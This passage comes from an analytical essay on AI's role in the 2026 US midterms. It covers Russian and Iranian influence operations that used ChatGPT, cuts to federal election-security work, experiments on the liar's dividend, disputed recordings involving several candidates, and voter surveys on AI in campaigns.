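The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators controlled the centre through an invented identity and recruited staff in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Real research by these employees made up much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including forging documents that they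 presented as leaks.

The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. A few of its claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. OpenAI called it the "most complex" operation of its kind, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). It was complex largely because the operators had to set up an organisation and recruit people who believed in it.

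The Iranian operation used AI for more of its work. Its operators invented seven Western journalists, and real news outlets ran nearly 100 articles under their names, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) also reported. CNA says the operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles and pitch them to editors, while Ahmed writes that they also used it to create the journalists and write copy. About a dozen outlets published or republished the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing "looked and felt and read authentic".

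The same operators posted many AI-written comments on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention. The articles did better because an editor had accepted them and the outlet's readers had some reason to trust it. Still, the number of articles doesn't measure how many people read them, and most of the outlets were small or medium-sized.

Placing articles under false names is an old method. Brandt recalls that Russia used an invented persona to get articles into several independent news sites in 2016, and that in 2020 it recruited real freelance journalists without telling them whom they were working for. AI let the Iranian operators place articles under false names without hiring fluent writers. This case is consistent with Haugen's warning that high-quality information operations had become very cheap, although the operators' costs are unknown.

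Neither operation seems to have targeted the midterms, and OpenAI described the content of both as geopolitical. Ahmed's October article on election deepfakes nevertheless opens with the Iranian journalists, which could give readers the impression that they were part of a campaign to influence the vote. The known operations had quite different targets:

| Operation | Target | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
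| Russian video about Talarico | Texas Senate race | more than 850,000 viewers in a day |
| Chinese ChatGPT accounts | American debates about AI | – |
| Russian research centre | Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, politics in Argentina and Bolivia | some claims drew official denials |
| Iranian fake journalists | readers of news outlets around the world | nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

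OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes the Chinese case, which is borderline because AI policy was an issue in some 2026 contests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August the company also banned accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

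The bans are a precaution that has stopped some activity, but OpenAI closed the Iranian accounts only after the articles had appeared. The operators could also switch to another company's chatbot or to a model that runs on their own computers.

### Who was watching for foreign interference

After the vote, CNA concluded that foreign meddling did not seem to have swayed it. American intelligence agencies do not seem to have published their own assessment by early December, but this is weak evidence either way, because they did not release their assessment of the 2022 midterms until December 2023.

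Until they publish one, most of the evidence comes from companies and independent monitors. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, wrote in September that their threat reports offer "a glimpse" of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT but not with other companies' models, and it chooses which cases to publish. Graphika can analyse how accounts behave in public, but may not be able to tell which tools they used. Foreign operators clearly used AI, but nobody has compared how well they did with and without it, so Senator Mark Warner's warning that AI could make foreign interference more effective belongs under "cannot be told".

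The federal government was much more active in 2024, when intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations during the campaign. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal agency for protecting election systems, cut back the training and free services it offered election officials, Norden told Hendrix. The government withdrew support for the centre where election officials, companies and national security agencies had shared information about threats.

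States replaced some of the federal support they had lost, and they were better prepared to disprove claims of miscounting than to trace a foreign video. Almost every American vote now leaves a paper record (Louisiana is the main exception), so officials can check the machines' totals against the ballots. Finding out who is behind an anonymous account takes intelligence that a county election office doesn't have. Restoring the federal programmes would not be simple. Norden said that many election officials would now turn down federal help, partly because the administration has made false claims about elections and partly because the people they used to work with are gone.

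## Whether AI made voters doubt what was true

Some researchers worried that people would see or hear about so many fakes that they would stop believing genuine recordings and accurate reports. This could happen even if no AI-generated ad ever changed a vote, and it worried these researchers more than the harm done when people believe false voting instructions, attack ads or Russian videos.

In two of the warnings that Axios published in September, Nate Persily feared that bad actors would dismiss real evidence as fake, and Sarah Kreps feared that constant vigilance would tire people into distrusting content by default. Persily also expected people who consume more artificial media to become worse at telling true from false, and thought they might care less about the difference.

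To test Persily's warning, researchers would look for politicians who call real material fake and voters who believe them. Kreps's warning could come true without any politician doing this, if voters became more suspicious of everything they saw.

### How the liar's dividend works

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote about the liar's dividend in 2019, when few people could make a good deepfake. It works like this:

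1. Somebody publishes a genuine recording that damages a politician.
2. The politician says that it is fake, or just that it might be.
3. Supporters, who would rather not believe the recording, now have a reason not to. Undecided voters become less sure.
4. Experts examine the recording, but this takes time, and they can rarely prove that a clip of unknown origin is authentic.
5. The politician loses less support than they would have lost by saying nothing. The difference is the dividend.

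The politician only has to make voters doubt the recording, not convince them that it is fake, and this can work even if voters are unbiased. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 genuine damaging recordings and one fake come out during a campaign, and that every politician involved claims the recording is fake. A voter who believes every recording will be right 97 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the time if there are 20 fakes instead of one.

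Some extra doubt is reasonable when fakes become common. This makes the harm harder to measure, because people who say in a survey that they trust recordings less may be sensibly cautious.

### Experiments on crying fake

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. None of the four was in office or running for office. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement the researchers had written, which falsely called the story fake.

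One version of the statement said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Two of the experiments compared reading about a scandal with watching it on video. The table gives the increase in support, compared with no response, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

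| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

Falsely calling a written story fake clearly helped politicians keep support. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of participants who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. That share fell to between 32 and 34 per cent when the politician falsely claimed the story was fake. Even members of the other party became less hostile. But participants saw the denial right after the scandal, which is probably when it works best, and few can have had strong feelings about politicians who had left office.

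Only one of the four tests found an effect against video. It came from an experiment in November 2022, when 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22 per cent in early 2021. If familiarity with deepfakes explains the difference, the tactic should have worked even better in 2026. But the November experiment also took place just after the midterms, when an attack on political opponents may have appealed more than usual.

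Video may have lost some credibility since then. In the Utah Valley University experiment, only half of the people who watched a genuine video called it real, although that study did not involve a politician with something to deny. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno did not test audio without pictures, which is easier to fake than video and figured in the biggest dispute of 2026.

It is less clear that the liar's dividend depends on claiming fakery. Another of the five experiments compared a claim of fakery with an ordinary denial and an apology. Claiming fakery won more support than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but only 0.06 more than an ordinary denial, and that smaller difference could have been chance. Most of the benefit may come from the denial itself, which politicians used long before AI.

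In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the false claim wiped out the gain, which was already small. The researchers had also expected false claims of fakery to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect compared with silence. Trust may have been too low to fall much further, since only 23 to 33 per cent of the participants who saw no response said they trusted the media. Still, this is some evidence that a politician can benefit from a false denial without making people more cynical about the news.

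### Genuine recordings called fake in 2026

The clearest case involved Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida. 93.1 Coast Country's *Randy Fine Appears to Look Into Ormond Mailbox While Canvassing* (2026) reported that on 16 August, two days before the state's primary, a doorbell camera in Ormond Beach filmed Fine ringing the bell, opening the resident's mailbox and flipping through several items. Fine's office confirmed to the celebrity news site TMZ that he was the man in the video. On 31 August, TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Refuses to Admit To Video Allegedly Showing Him Looking* (2026) reported that Fine could not remember the incident and questioned whether the footage was real.

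Fine told a reporter that the footage "might have been an AI video" (Goodwin, 2026, *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*). No one has measured how many people believed this, but it had little chance of working because his own office had already confirmed the footage, and TMZ reported the remark almost two weeks after the primary. Fine was also raising a general doubt about a video, which failed in both experiments that tried it.

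In Goodwin's one other example, President Trump told Fox News that images showing evidence of an American strike on an Iranian school could have been faked. Trump was not on the ballot, and it would be hard to separate the remark's effect on the midterms from the war's.

The most damaging dispute was about a recording that may or may not be genuine. In November 2025, a Reddit user posted a 25-second audio clip labelled as the voice of Jeremy Moss, a Jewish state senator running for Congress in Michigan. The speaker says the entire purpose of the campaign is to make sure America continues to support Israel. Few people noticed the clip until 21 July 2026, when Aisha Farooqi, one of Moss's opponents in the Democratic primary, shared it on X, according to NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’*. A later post by an advocacy group had more than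 1.5 million views. Its captions quoted the speaker as saying that Israel uses the United States as a "pawn", but nobody says this in the clip.

Moss called the clip "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication". For the *Washington Post* article by Goodwin, Hany Farid ran it through his company's detection model and found no evidence of AI. He didn't hear any splices, and the file's metadata suggested an iPhone recording. A second expert, Henk van Ess, also found no evidence of AI using a different detection tool. But neither expert could authenticate the clip or confirm that the voice was Moss's, and someone could have changed its meaning by cutting out context.

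Moss may therefore have been dismissing a genuine recording or correctly denouncing a fake. His Republican opponent, Ethan Baker, suggested a third possibility, that Moss was objecting to the false captions. The case cannot count as a liar's dividend until someone establishes which is true. Moss won the primary by more than 26,000 votes on 4 August, before he publicly called the clip fake, so the denial cannot explain his victory.

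The denial also did not end the story. On 20 August the streamer Hasan Piker discussed the clip in a monologue about American Jews and Israel. Politicians from both parties condemned the monologue, and Abdul El-Sayed, who had campaigned with Piker, had to distance himself from it during his Senate race. When Goodwin wrote about the clip on 9 September, voters still had no way of knowing whether it was real.

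A dispute about James Talarico ended much faster. On 11 October an X account posted a 47-second phone call in which a woman at an Ohio mental health clinic seemed to say that Talarico had just left its care. He had been out of public view from 30 September to 9 October, and his campaign said that he had the flu. The clinic said the same day that it had never treated him, and Talarico wrote that he had never been to Ohio. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) does not say whether AI made the recording, but the clinic could rebut the claim without knowing that because it knew who its patients were. Nobody with similar direct knowledge has come forward about the Moss clip.

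Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell, told Goodwin that the Moss case would be "repeated in every single congressional district in different ways". Only a handful of such disputes became widely known, though there are 435 districts. These examples are not a systematic count, and local cases may have escaped national attention. But the tactic only works if a politician publicly calls something fake, so its widespread use would be easier to notice than, for example, cloned-voice phone calls.

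Persily's warning that people would dismiss real evidence as fake partly came true. Fine and Trump both did this, but there are few known cases and no sign that either of them gained votes from it. Persily expected this to be the "main harm" from AI, but we can't tell whether it was because nobody has measured the harms on a common scale.

### What voters thought of AI in campaigns

Two figures can look like evidence that AI is damaging public trust: the 73 per cent of voters who object to AI-generated images or video in campaign ads, and the 95 per cent who object to invented statements by an opponent. eNCA attributes both to the political consultants' foundation, whose October survey questioned 1,568 likely voters. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, also gave the share who still objected if the campaign disclosed its use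 of AI:

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable | Unacceptable even with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

These answers measure disapproval of a tactic, and someone can strongly disapprove of fake videos while still trusting the news and the vote count. Objections also rise steeply with the amount of deception, which suggests that voters care about the truth more than Persily feared.

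The 73 per cent who objected to AI images in campaign ads were probably expressing a general dislike of AI as well as distrust of elections. Gallup found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents also disapprove of businesses using AI to create people or voices in ordinary advertisements, which have nothing to do with elections. Among people under 30, 73 per cent call this unacceptable.

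Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a poll by FIRE, a free-speech organisation, two-thirds of respondents called it unacceptable to make a realistic AI ad that shows a candidate at an event they never attended. That is far below 95 per cent, perhaps because inventing a candidate's words seems worse than faking their attendance. In the same poll, 43 per cent wanted campaigns' use of AI treated the same as their use of older editing tools.

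Even the effect on candidates is uncertain. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* asked 1,000 people in May about a campaign that used AI to write its website, ads and canvassing scripts. About 45 per cent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 44 per cent said it would make no difference, and 11 per cent said they would be more likely to. People are often wrong about how they would react, particularly when the other candidate belongs to a party they dislike.

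A Marist survey from March, cited by FiftyPlusOne, comes closer to measuring distrust. It found that 85 per cent of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. But respondents were predicting what would happen eight months later, and people can expect misinformation to spread without doubting what they see themselves. Americans were also worried well before the current tools existed. In 2019, 90 per cent told Pew Research Center that altered videos and images cause confusion.

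Evidence for the exhaustion that Kreps described is limited. In the poll that Rafferty reported, 43 per cent of voters said AI ads had fooled them, and those voters may now doubt more of what they see. The best support is the consultants' experiment on disclaimers, in which a notice about AI lowered trust even in an ad made without AI, so a warning can make people suspicious of genuine footage. Campaigns & Elections adds that the drop in trust was less common among viewers who knew more about technology. If so, people may become less suspicious as they get used to AI, whereas Kreps would expect the opposite.

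The October survey also found that, of those who had received election information from an AI-generated search summary, only 53 per cent knew that AI had written it. This suggests that many voters were not especially vigilant, since people who were constantly on guard would presumably have noticed. By the rules set out earlier, Kreps's warning belongs under "cannot be told", because none of these surveys asked the same people at different times how suspicious they were of genuine material.

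### The claim that AI damaged trust instead of changing votes

Experts told CNA that the real harm from AI may lie in division and lost trust. Like the claim that AI changed votes, this is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

Some of the reasons to expect small effects on votes also apply to division. The average ad that Coppock and colleagues tested barely made viewers dislike its target, so an ad like that is unlikely to make them hate the other party. Most of the hostility on television also came from ordinary ads, because there were so many more of them.

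Trust could still be easier to damage than voting intentions. Most voters want a particular party to win, and campaigns work to keep them loyal, but hardly anyone campaigns for trust in recordings. News coverage of deepfakes also reaches people who never see the ads, and the damage might build up over several elections. These are good reasons to study the question, but they are not evidence that trust fell.

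To show that trust fell, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after the campaign, preferably of the same people. They should ask separately about trust in news, trust in the vote count and belief in genuine recordings, because one can change without the others. To measure division, they could ask people to rate their own party and the other one, and see whether the gap grew.

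The AP-NORC survey could provide part of the baseline for whether people can tell what is true, because it ran before sponsors had spent most of their money on AI-generated ads. Its margin of error is 4.1 points. If a second survey of the same size repeated the questions after the election, an answer would have to change by about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the comparison could miss a smaller but real loss of trust.

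Even a large change in trust would not show that AI had caused it. After an election, people whose party won tend to become more confident in the vote count, and those whose party lost become less confident. Suppose trust rose by 15 points among Democrats after their victory in 2026 and fell by 15 among Republicans. If the two groups were the same size, average trust would not change, but the gap between the parties would shift by 30 points. This could happen without any influence from AI.

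Voters' doubts also had older causes. Trust in the media was already very low in the experiments of 2021 and 2022, before most people had used generative AI. Persily told Axios that Americans were losing faith in elite institutions and that AI "exacerbates that trend". Donald Trump's claims about noncitizens voting also gave people a reason unrelated to AI to distrust elections.

Researchers could isolate AI's contribution in two ways. They could compare media markets, as in the study of votes proposed earlier, but measure changes in trust. They could also run an experiment in which some participants see several deepfake attack ads over a few weeks and others see ordinary ads making the same accusations. All participants would then judge whether a set of genuine recordings was real. If those who had seen the deepfakes judged more of the recordings to be fake, AI would be the likely cause.

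The Moss clip shows how hard it is to blame AI for division. It intensified a bitter argument among Democrats about Israel and antisemitism, but that argument was already years old, and Piker's monologue was real. AI may have contributed mainly by making Moss's denial plausible and keeping anyone from settling the matter. If the clip had appeared in 2016, people might have accepted it sooner and argued just as fiercely about what it said.

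CNA's experts said only that the harm "may" have happened. They could be right, but for now their claim belongs under "cannot be told". It has less support than the claim that AI did not decide the midterms, which is backed by decades of research on political advertising.
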